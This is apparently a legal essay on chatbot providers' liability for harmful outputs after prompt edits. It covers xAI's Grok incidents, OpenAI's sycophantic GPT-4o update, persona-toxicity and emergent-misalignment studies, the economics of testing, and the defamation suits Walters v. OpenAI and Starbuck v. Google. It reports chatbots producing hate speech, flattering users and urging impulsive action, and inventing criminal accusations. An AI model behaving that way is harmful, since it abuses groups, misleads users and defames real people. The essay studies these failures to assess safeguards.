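Researchers had measured the effect of such instructions long before July 2025. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to tell ChatGPT to speak exactly like a given persona. They tried 90 personas, including politicians, journalists, athletes and generic characters such as "a bad person", and collected more than half a million replies from the same underlying model in March 2023.

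In the main test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to comment on countries, religions, races, professions and other subjects, mostly with requests such as "Say something bad about" each one. An automated tool scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how likely its rudeness was to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers asked each question five times and kept the worst score. These scores averaged 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 with the persona of "a good person" and 0.62 with "a bad person". The chance that ChatGPT would answer a request for something toxic, instead of declining, rose from 13 per cent with no persona to 96 per cent with "a bad person".

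The milder personas are more informative, because no sensible provider tells its chatbot to be a bad person. Businesspeople averaged 0.15, athletes 0.24 and journalists 0.29, compared with 0.40 for dictators. An instruction to imitate a journalist does not look dangerous, yet on average it more than doubled the score. These figures overstate what ordinary users would see, because the questions invited abusive replies and only the worst of five replies counted. A plaintiff can still use them to show that the risk was known, and does not need to prove that it was common. The results had been public for more than two years when xAI told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts around it.

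Liu, Feng and colleagues (*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, 2025) repeated the test in Chinese on four newer models (Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan). They again put the persona in the system prompt, asked about 240 social groups, and gathered over 1.4 million replies. They compared each score with the same model's score on the same question without a persona. When the question asked for something toxic, the "hateful" persona multiplied Qwen's typical score by about 9.4. In DeepSeek, "nasty" multiplied the score more than tenfold even on some milder questions. Hunyuan, which refused most often, changed little, with ratios of about 1 to 1.3 for strongly negative personas. Ernie's ratio passed 40 for one persona even when the question asked for something good, but its score without a persona was so close to zero that a small rise produces a large ratio.

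Anyone reading the instruction to adopt a "nasty" persona could have predicted that the chatbot would abuse some group, and the law normally requires no more precision than that. Nobody would have predicted the particular groups. DeepSeek's most toxic replies under this persona were about younger sisters, Qwen's were about rural people and Hunyuan's were about sons.

Liu and colleagues also sent some requests ten times. The share that Qwen refused fell from about 30 per cent to under 20 per cent, and Hunyuan's fell from nearly 50 per cent to just over 30 per cent. The chatbots had no memory of earlier requests, so the fall probably reflects the extra chances to get an answer. Users of a chatbot on a social network have an enormous number of chances, so a provider that sees one refusal in a test learns little about whether the chatbot will eventually answer.

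### Experiments that retrained the model

A second group of experiments concerns "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. These experiments are more alarming but less relevant to a configuration change, because they all used fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training on a smaller set of examples.

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, money and car maintenance and tested them on 44 unrelated questions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Asked for quick ways to make money, a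 model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

These results put any company that retrains a model on notice that the damage may spread far beyond the subject of the training. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Prompts might carry a similar risk, since a prompt could conceivably activate the same pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

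There is also evidence against treating an edited prompt as equivalent to retraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models trained on insecure code with ordinary models told to play eight toxic characters, using a standard questionnaire about moral values. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but none reproduced the retrained models' pattern of answers. In a suit over an edited prompt, an expert who cites emergent misalignment should expect an objection, and a plaintiff would do better to rely on the persona experiments.

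### Can a provider say that nobody could have known?

A well-prepared provider would use much of this research in its defence. It would argue that nobody can predict an instruction's effect from its wording. The same persona that transformed Qwen had little effect on Hunyuan, and Neumann and colleagues found contradictory evidence on how reliably models follow their prompts. Emergent misalignment surprised the specialists who discovered it. The provider would add that companies edit prompts constantly, mostly to change tools, formatting and procedures, and that hardly any of those edits hurt anyone. When one does, lawyers pick out a single line from thousands of words and tell the jury that the danger was obvious.

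The argument from unpredictability is partly right. Nobody could have predicted "MechaHitler" from the instructions, and a court should not expect it. But the differences between models matter less to a provider that knows which model it runs, because it can put hostile questions to that model before and after the edit. xAI published its experiments identifying the three lines within four days of the first complaints, and it could have run similar tests before the release. It would have had to guess which questions to ask, whereas afterwards it could replay the bad threads. Having to guess is a good excuse for missing a bizarre trigger, but a poor one for failing to test threads that already contain hate speech, which are an obvious thing to try on a chatbot told to match their tone.

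Even the unexpected effects of retraining are becoming a little easier to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The finding is partial and concerns training, but a provider arguing that emergent misalignment was unforeseeable would still have to address it.

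The fact that many edits are harmless protects a provider whose change to table formatting somehow produces a slur. It doesn't help much when the edit loosens a restriction on offensive content or tells the chatbot to imitate users. Such an edit should be compared with others of its type, and in the persona experiments the effects were broadly in the direction the words suggested. Providers also hold the records that would show how often such edits go wrong, and a plaintiff can demand them.

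The point about hindsight is the hardest to answer. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision not to pay for a flood precaution. One group judged the decision in advance, at a mock hearing, and only 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution. Another group was told that a flood had happened and considered similar evidence at a mock trial, where 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference. Susan and Gary LaBine reported a similar effect in 1996, when they asked people about a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. People who learned that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

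Jurors who have read Grok's praise for Hitler will surely be affected in the same way, and the Restatement leaves more of the foreseeability question to jurors than the older approach did. Telling them to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough. The fairest remedy is to give the most weight to evidence from before the output appeared, including test results, internal warnings and published research. The parties could also show the edit to engineers who don't know what happened and ask what they would expect.

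Unlike a flood, a chatbot conversation can be rerun, and the reruns that help to prove causation can also show how likely the hateful replies were. If they appear in one run out of ten, the jury does not have to rely on its feeling that disaster was inevitable. A rate of one in a million would support the provider, at least for a product with few users. The rate shows only what a test would have revealed, so the jury must also decide whether a reasonable provider would have run one.

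### When nobody approved the words

When a developer deliberately changes an instruction, the first question is what the approved wording made likely. xAI's published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims made crude generalisations about groups easy to foresee. Praise for Hitler was an extreme example of the same kind of output, and its extremity alone would not make it unforeseeable. xAI could point out that the instruction also required claims to be well substantiated, which a reasonable person might have expected to exclude Nazi propaganda. But models were known to follow qualifications loosely, so I don't think it was safe to rely on that expectation without a test.

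If the change was accidental, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable provider would have expected its release process to let obsolete instructions back in, as xAI says happened in July. Software companies have long known that updates can bring back old code. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after an update reactivated obsolete code on one of its servers.

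The plaintiff must then connect that failure to his injury, and xAI's record of why it deleted the text may matter more here than any expert testimony. If engineers deleted the three lines because they had produced abusive replies, abuse is the risk that made it careless to let the lines return. If they deleted them because replies were too long, xAI could cite the broken-toe example and argue that wordiness was the only foreseeable result. The plaintiff could still argue that anyone who reread the lines would have seen the greater danger.

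For an unauthorised change, the question is whether the provider should have expected an employee to get round its controls. The February 2025 edit had already shown xAI that this could happen, so the May edit was easier to foresee than it would have been in January. xAI could not have foreseen the exact wording, but it probably did not need to. A company that lets one person change its prompt on his own judgement should expect him to add something false or inflammatory on a subject he cares about. An edit meant to destroy a private enemy's reputation is harder to foresee, and a court might treat it as outside the risk.

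A harmful output can also become foreseeable after an edit goes live. The couple in Thompson were at home for several hours after the storm without noticing the trampoline on the road, and the Supreme Court of Iowa counted this among the facts a jury could hold against them. Even if xAI's engineers could not have foreseen the harmful outputs on the night of 7 July, they had examples by the next morning, and the faulty code was still running.

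## How much testing is reasonable before a change goes live?

A jury that finds a harmful output was foreseeable must still decide what a reasonable provider would have done to prevent it. Courts have said very little about this for chatbots, so lawyers argue from older cases. Two of the most important concern barges that sank in 1928 and 1944. Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, wrote both opinions.

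### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and later invented a story to explain his absence.

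In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge had been careless in leaving it unattended. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. For example, if a $100 precaution would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $500, so a reasonable person would spend the $100.

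Hand put no figures into his formula, and juries rarely do either. Judges usually ask them only what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still a good guide to which evidence matters, provided the burden of a precaution (B) is compared with the harm that the precaution would prevent. For example, a test that catches half of all faults removes only half of the expected loss.

Carroll Towing is a case about monitoring. Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking because an attendant on board would have noticed the leak and called two nearby tugs that carried pumps. He did not blame the owner for the barge breaking loose, because the men adjusting the ropes would have ignored an attendant anyway. The owner could therefore recover all its losses from the collision but only two thirds of its losses from the sinking.

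A court could divide a chatbot incident in a similar way. Even if no reasonable test would have caught a fault before release, the provider may be liable for posts that appeared after a competent monitor would have noticed the first ones. Hand required an attendant only during working hours in daylight, since attendants have to go ashore sometimes. That limit would not much help a provider that released a change at eleven at night, as xAI did in July 2025, because the provider chose the hour and software can monitor posts overnight.

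### Industry custom and official standards

A provider will often argue that it tested as much as its competitors did. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. A radio forecast would have persuaded a careful captain to shelter, but the radios on both tugs belonged to the captains and didn't work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a radio cost little and a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

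Custom still counts as evidence. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, and he relied on four other tows having already taken shelter after hearing a milder forecast. A company that tests none of its prompt edits will look careless if several other chatbot companies test all of theirs, but a jury can find that they all should test even if none of them do. Courts give doctors more deference, generally judging them by the practice of their profession. Software developers are unlikely to get the same treatment because they have no comparable licensing system.

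Courts treat written standards much as they treat custom. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions on technologies from ladders to cars. They found that defendants almost never win just by complying with a standard and rarely lose for breaking one. Their sample is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but the finding fits the older case law. They add that AI standards deserve less weight than most, because engineers wrote them before the industry had much experience of accidents.

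A company's own rules can hurt it more than an outside standard. Hurwitz and Lu note that a plaintiff can use the fact that a company departed from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence if doing so increased the risk. xAI promised in May 2025 that nobody would edit Grok's prompt without review, so a jury could ask why old instructions returned in July without anyone catching them. The promise alone probably didn't create a legal duty, because courts generally require that somebody relied on such a promise or that it made matters worse.

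Judges may eventually get more specific guidance from the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project the Institute's Council approved in October 2024. Its advisers include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (May 2026), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, summarises an interview with Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading the project. The summary discusses testing, monitoring and guardrails as parts of reasonable care.

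The American Law Institute's project was still at an early stage in autumn 2026, with a meeting on a preliminary draft scheduled for 30 October. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation to a separate project. It will therefore offer little direct help to a teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster, though it might help a user whom someone beats up after reading a violent post.

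### Precautions for a prompt edit

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published the main American standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It covers whole AI systems, so it can apply to a changed prompt as well as a new model. But it is voluntary and general. *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes the law professor Bryan Choi, who describes much of it as "underdetermined". An expert witness could use the framework to explain what a sensible process looks like, but it doesn't specify how many tests an edit needs.

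The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed, but its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Companies that sign the code must revisit their risk assessments after a material change, which could include giving a model new tools. Telling a chatbot to be blunter would rarely count as a material change. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish also concentrate on severe dangers from new capabilities.

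The cheapest precaution is to require a second engineer to read and approve each edit before it takes effect. This should stop most unauthorised changes, but only if the software enforces the rule. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and an employee got round it. To catch accidental changes as well, the reviewer should see the complete text that the model will receive, not just the lines of code that changed. NIST's framework calls for clear responsibilities and change management, which would include this kind of review, but it doesn't specifically require it.

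Reading an instruction does not reliably reveal its effects, so the provider can also run a fixed set of test prompts before and after each edit and use software to compare the replies. If this happens automatically just before release, the provider does not have to recognise an edit as risky, or even know that somebody has made one. OpenAI runs large sets of automated tests on new models, and a provider can use the same technique to test edited instructions.

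In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad replies. It suits a chatbot whose users will do the same. OpenAI says it reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features. Red teaming every small edit would be expensive, but after Tay and the persona experiments, skipping it is hard to justify when an edit tells a public chatbot to imitate its users.

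The provider can also release a change to a small share of users first, as software companies have done for years. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* attributed about 70 per cent of outages to changes to live systems and recommended gradual releases and quick reversals. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its customers without a staged release and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A Georgia judge later allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the fault.

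Delta's allegation would be harder to make about a chatbot, because a bad instruction may produce a harmful reply only occasionally, whereas CrowdStrike's update crashed nearly every computer it reached. The case still makes it difficult for a provider to argue that a configuration change is too minor to test.

Monitoring and rollback limit the harm from faults that testing misses. Software can scan live replies for slurs, threats and accusations, and an engineer can restore the last good version immediately. NIST's framework covers monitoring after release, including incident response and recovery, so a plaintiff can find more support in an official standard for this precaution than for any other. Rollback should also be easier for a prompt than for a model, because the provider only has to restore the old text.

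### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few public accounts by a company of how a bad release passed its tests. It covers the update that led GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI had retrained the model, but a provider could rely on the same kinds of test when editing a prompt.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The new model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

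OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

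Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its measurements looked good. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, less than the week reported in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

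If somebody had suffered a compensable injury from the update, OpenAI could have shown a jury a serious testing process with mostly favourable results, unlike a company that ran no tests at all. The plaintiff's best evidence would be that OpenAI knew about the risk, had no test for it and released the model despite its testers' unease. Adding a test for flattery would surely have been a small burden compared with the possible harm to so many users.

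The A/B test measured whether users liked the replies, so it could miss harm to other people, which matters especially in cases about hateful or defamatory posts. A user who asks a chatbot to mock a neighbour may give the reply a thumbs-up, but the test does not collect the neighbour's reaction. Releasing a change to a few users first protects outsiders only if the provider also checks what the replies say about them.

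OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before release. These commitments concern model updates. OpenAI describes no tests of the prompt edit it made that Sunday night, even though the edit reached the same users. A plaintiff in a later case could quote one of the lessons OpenAI drew from the episode, that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

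### An illustration with assumed numbers

Suppose a chatbot publishes a million replies a day and an edit makes one in every 10,000 seriously harmful. These figures are invented and do not describe Grok. The edit would cause about 100 harmful replies a day, or about 67 in the 16 hours that xAI's faulty code was live.

The provider might easily miss this fault in testing. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that *n* tests produce none is 0.9999 to the power of *n*. For 1,000 tests that is about 90 per cent, so 1,000 harmless replies would be almost no evidence that the fault is absent. The chance falls to 5 per cent only at about 30,000 tests. In general, if *n* tests produce no failures, the provider can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The tests must also be independent and representative of real use, so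 asking one question 30,000 times would not be enough.

If each test costs 10 cents, including automatic grading and a person's time to check suspicious replies, the full set costs $3,000. If one harmful reply in 50 causes an injury the law compensates, with an average loss of $30,000, an edit with this fault would cause about $40,200 of loss in 16 hours. Most edits do not have the fault, and P depends on the type of edit.

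| | Edit that loosens a limit on offensive content | Edit to table formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that the edit has the fault | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected loss without testing | $8,040 | $40 |
| Loss that 30,000 tests would prevent | about $7,600 | about $38 |
| Cost of 30,000 tests | $3,000 | $3,000 |

On these assumptions, releasing the first edit without the full set of tests would be careless, but releasing the second without them would be reasonable. Lawyers would dispute every figure, and a single serious assault could multiply the loss. The difference between the two edits is more reliable than either dollar amount because it depends on how likely each edit is to cause trouble.

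The comparison is much less favourable to a provider that skipped well-chosen tests. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies only in threads that already contain hate speech, which are one in 1,000, and that it copies the abuse in a tenth of them. The overall rate of harmful replies is still 1 in 10,000. But if the provider tests only hateful threads, 30 tests have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Those tests cost $3, plus the one-time work of collecting the threads, so they are worth running even before a formatting change.

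How much testing is reasonable also depends on the size of the audience. A chatbot that publishes 10,000 replies a day would produce fewer than one harmful reply in 16 hours, and the expected loss from the riskier edit would fall to about $80. A small company could then reasonably skip the $3,000 test. The test costs a large company the same amount, but skipping it would expose a hundred times as many people.

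Releasing the change to 1 per cent of users for a day would produce about one harmful reply instead of 100. Releasing it to everyone and rolling it back after an hour would produce about four. Both measures depend on a person or an automated check noticing the problem, and at this failure rate a reviewer who reads a few hundred replies will probably see nothing wrong.

### Objections to a duty to test

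Providers can fairly object that no amount of testing finds every rare failure. Failures caused by an edit are even harder to detect when the old version already fails occasionally. If an edit doubles a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the provider would need nearly half a million runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Negligence law does not require that much testing, only precautions whose benefits justify their burden, so a provider that ran sensible tests and missed a one-in-a-million reply should normally win. The objection is weak when the wording of the edit showed what to test.

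Test prompts may also differ from real threads, which contain slang, jokes, images and determined attempts at manipulation. NIST acknowledged in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a system. A provider can reduce the gap by testing the edited instructions on a copy of recent traffic without publishing the replies. In the illustration, 30,000 replies is only 3 per cent of one day's traffic. This method is easiest for a chatbot that answers public posts, because reusing private conversations raises privacy problems. Recent traffic also will not show how users will behave once they discover that the chatbot has become easier to provoke.

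The most serious objection is that a provider that finds its chatbot threatening people may hesitate to correct it if every edit needs 30,000 tests. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit was probably sensible even if nobody tested it thoroughly. But the law already takes emergencies into account, and delay is part of the burden in Hand's formula. Restoring a version that ran safely the day before also needs much less testing than a new instruction written under pressure. A provider that can roll back within minutes will seldom have to choose between speed and care, so the objection partly supports having that ability.

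Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), the other professor leading the American Law Institute's project, generally defends negligence as the main source of liability for AI developers. But he warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. If a test fails, the provider learns of a danger, and a plaintiff can later show the result to a jury.

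If a provider doesn't test a change, a jury can still find that it should have, but the plaintiff may struggle to prove what a test would have shown. For some of these cases, Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that is not existing law. If a model behaves much as a person would in committing an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. A careful provider would then need its test records to answer the claim. Ramakrishnan thinks that regulation before release is also urgently needed.

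Fathom, an AI policy group, doubts that jurors can judge these decisions, because they may have to decide years later which tests a company should have chosen in a young and confused field. The worry is reasonable, especially given the evidence on hindsight, but it applies more to subtle choices between tests than to a decision to run none. In The T.J. Hooper, Hand could look to what other captains had done earlier the same day. A jury could similarly compare how a provider tested the disputed edit with how it tested its other edits that month.

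### Later fixes and apologies

After a scandal, a provider usually deletes the instructions blamed for it, adds tests and publishes an explanation. An injured person will want to show all of this to the jury. In federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* excludes evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely, if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff therefore cannot use the new tests to prove that the old ones were inadequate. States have their own versions of the rule, and California's Supreme Court has held that California's does not apply to strict product liability.

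The exclusion has exceptions. If a provider claims that it could not feasibly have tested prompt edits, the plaintiff may respond with evidence that the provider began testing them the following week. The provider can usually avoid this by conceding that testing was feasible and arguing only that it was unnecessary. A plaintiff may also use a later fix to prove control. *§ 13.08 Admissibility for Other Purposes*, from a treatise on evidence, describes a highway contractor that put up warning signs after an accident. The court admitted evidence of the signs to show that the contractor controlled the site, but not to show that it had been negligent. A business that denies controlling its chatbot's instructions could face similar evidence if it later rewrote them. Each exception applies only if the provider disputes the point that the evidence is meant to prove.

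Suppose a plaintiff sues only the business that runs a chatbot, and the separate company that trained the model then changes the model's built-in guidelines. *§ 13.05. Third-Party Remedial Measures* explains that the rule against using later fixes to prove fault does not exclude a fix by a non-party. The judge may still exclude it, because a change by the model's developer is weak evidence that the business was at fault.

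People harmed by the same edit may be able to use different evidence, depending on when they were harmed. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, as the drafters' 1997 note in the *2010 US Code* (2010) explains. If a provider partly fixes a prompt at noon, someone the chatbot defamed at 10 a.m. generally cannot use the fix to prove negligence, but someone it defamed at 2 p.m. can, because the fix came before her injury and shows that the provider already knew of the problem. Likewise, the rule would not exclude evidence of the controls xAI announced in May 2025 from a suit over posts made that July.

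The law protects apologies and explanations less than repairs. A plaintiff can normally use a company's public statements against it, and those statements are not measures that would have prevented the injury. Some states exclude expressions of sympathy from evidence, often only when doctors make them, but many of those laws still allow admissions of fault. Courts have disagreed about whether internal investigations are protected, though many treat the analysis of what went wrong as separate from the repair that followed. On that view, a jury could not treat xAI's deletion of the three lines as proof of negligence, but it could hear that xAI had identified those lines as the cause through experiments.

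## What have US courts decided in defamation suits against chatbots?

Evidence of poor testing helps a defamation plaintiff only if it satisfies that tort's rules about fault, and American courts have said little about how those rules apply to chatbots. By October 2026, OpenAI had won a suit in Georgia after both sides gathered evidence, while Google had failed to get two others dismissed at the start, in Delaware and Illinois. Other suits settled or went to arbitration before a judge ruled on what the chatbot had written. None of these cases depended on a configuration change, but they show what proof plaintiffs have lacked, and an edited instruction could sometimes provide it.

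### Fault under Sullivan and Gertz

Before 1964, a newspaper in many states could owe damages for a false statement even if it had been careful. The Supreme Court changed this for public officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement that contained several small errors, including how many times police had arrested Martin Luther King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a jury, although the advertisement did not name him. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice. It feared that people would otherwise criticise the government only when they could prove every detail. The Court later extended the rule to public figures.

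Actual malice is much harder to prove than carelessness. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a speaker is reckless if he actually had serious doubts about the truth of what he published. A reporter who checked nothing but believed his story will usually win. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not."

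The Supreme Court set a different rule for private individuals in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A magazine published by the John Birch Society had falsely portrayed Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a Communist with a criminal record. The Court reasoned that private people have less opportunity to answer in the press and have not sought public attention. States may therefore let them recover without proving actual malice, but must still require some degree of fault, and most states chose negligence.

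Gertz also limits the damages that private plaintiffs can recover. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation and loss of reputation as well as lost income. The plaintiff must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages that a jury presumes without proof of harm. The Court relaxed this limit in 1985 for statements on purely private matters. A schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster could win by proving negligence, but a senator with the same evidence of fault would lose.

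Some people are public figures only on subjects where they have sought influence. This has mattered in the chatbot suits because several plaintiffs are broadcasters or activists who had to meet the harder standard for public figures.

### Whose state of mind counts?

No employee reviews a chatbot's statements before they appear, and defence lawyers emphasise this. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists the argument that "hallucinations", the false statements a model invents, do not result from human choice and so cannot show that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

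Sullivan also gives the provider some help. The Times had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the people who accepted the advertisement had not checked them. The Supreme Court refused to treat the newspaper as knowing everything in its files, because the required state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for the publication. By the same reasoning, an accurate biography in a model's training data does not prove that anyone at the provider knew the chatbot's version was false.

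However, the argument about human choice goes too far if it means that only the moment of writing counts. Employees also make choices when they write the instructions, approve the release and decide how to handle complaints. A newspaper's doubts about a story normally count only if it has them before printing, but a chatbot publishes a new statement each time it answers, so what an employee learns on Monday can affect the provider's liability if the chatbot repeats the same falsehood on Tuesday.

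Actual malice is harder to prove when knowledge is divided between employees. Suppose an engineer knows only that a new instruction makes the chatbot more likely to accuse people, and a colleague who handles complaints knows only that a particular accusation is false. A court that follows Sullivan probably can't combine what they know to find actual malice. A private plaintiff could use the same facts more easily, because a jury considering negligence can ask why the company had no way of connecting them.

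### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board included Riehl. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the suit, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* points out.

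Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, and the version he was using was trained on material that predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court at first refused to dismiss the case, without explanation. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. She gave three independent reasons, concerning the meaning of the output, OpenAI's fault and Walters's damages. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length.

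Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts" without trying to verify it. She relied on the disclaimers, Riehl's experience with ChatGPT and the date of its training data. She added that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also emphasises the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he was not convinced.

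The ruling on meaning depends heavily on this one reader, who was sceptical and checked the answer. A post by Grok in a thread on X may have thousands of readers. Some will believe it, and many will never have seen xAI's terms of service.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would sometimes invent facts. Judge Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which would amount to strict liability. Walters also had no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or how OpenAI fell short of them.

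Walters also lacked sufficient evidence of actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described him as a nationally known public figure. Judge Cason agreed that he was a public figure because his programme had an audience of 1.2 million each quarter-hour, and classed him as a limited-purpose public figure for the embezzlement statement. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users, and Walters offered no evidence in reply. He had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

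The suit would have failed anyway because Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss and was not seeking compensation for one. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. His admission also ruled out presumed damages, which would have required proof of actual malice in any case because the subject was of public concern.

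Because Walters's claim was so weak, the decision reveals little about how a stronger one would fare, according to the commentary on Eric Goldman's blog. The decision comes from a state trial court and does not bind other courts. The negligence ruling is still useful to later plaintiffs because it identifies the evidence that Walters failed to collect.

That ruling is also in tension with The T.J. Hooper, under which a jury can find a whole industry careless. Judge Cason measured care by the skill that members of a publisher's profession normally exercise. Under that test, the largest chatbot companies could mostly set the standard by which courts judge them, and smaller companies might struggle to meet it.

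### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Later that month the employee told Starbuck that she had been unable to help and had resigned.

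According to his complaint, the falsehoods continued. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He sued in Delaware that October over 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October. They included invented accusations of rape and stalking, a fictitious ex-wife, and a guilty plea after a shooting that never happened. Four were claims that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of the 22 were true.

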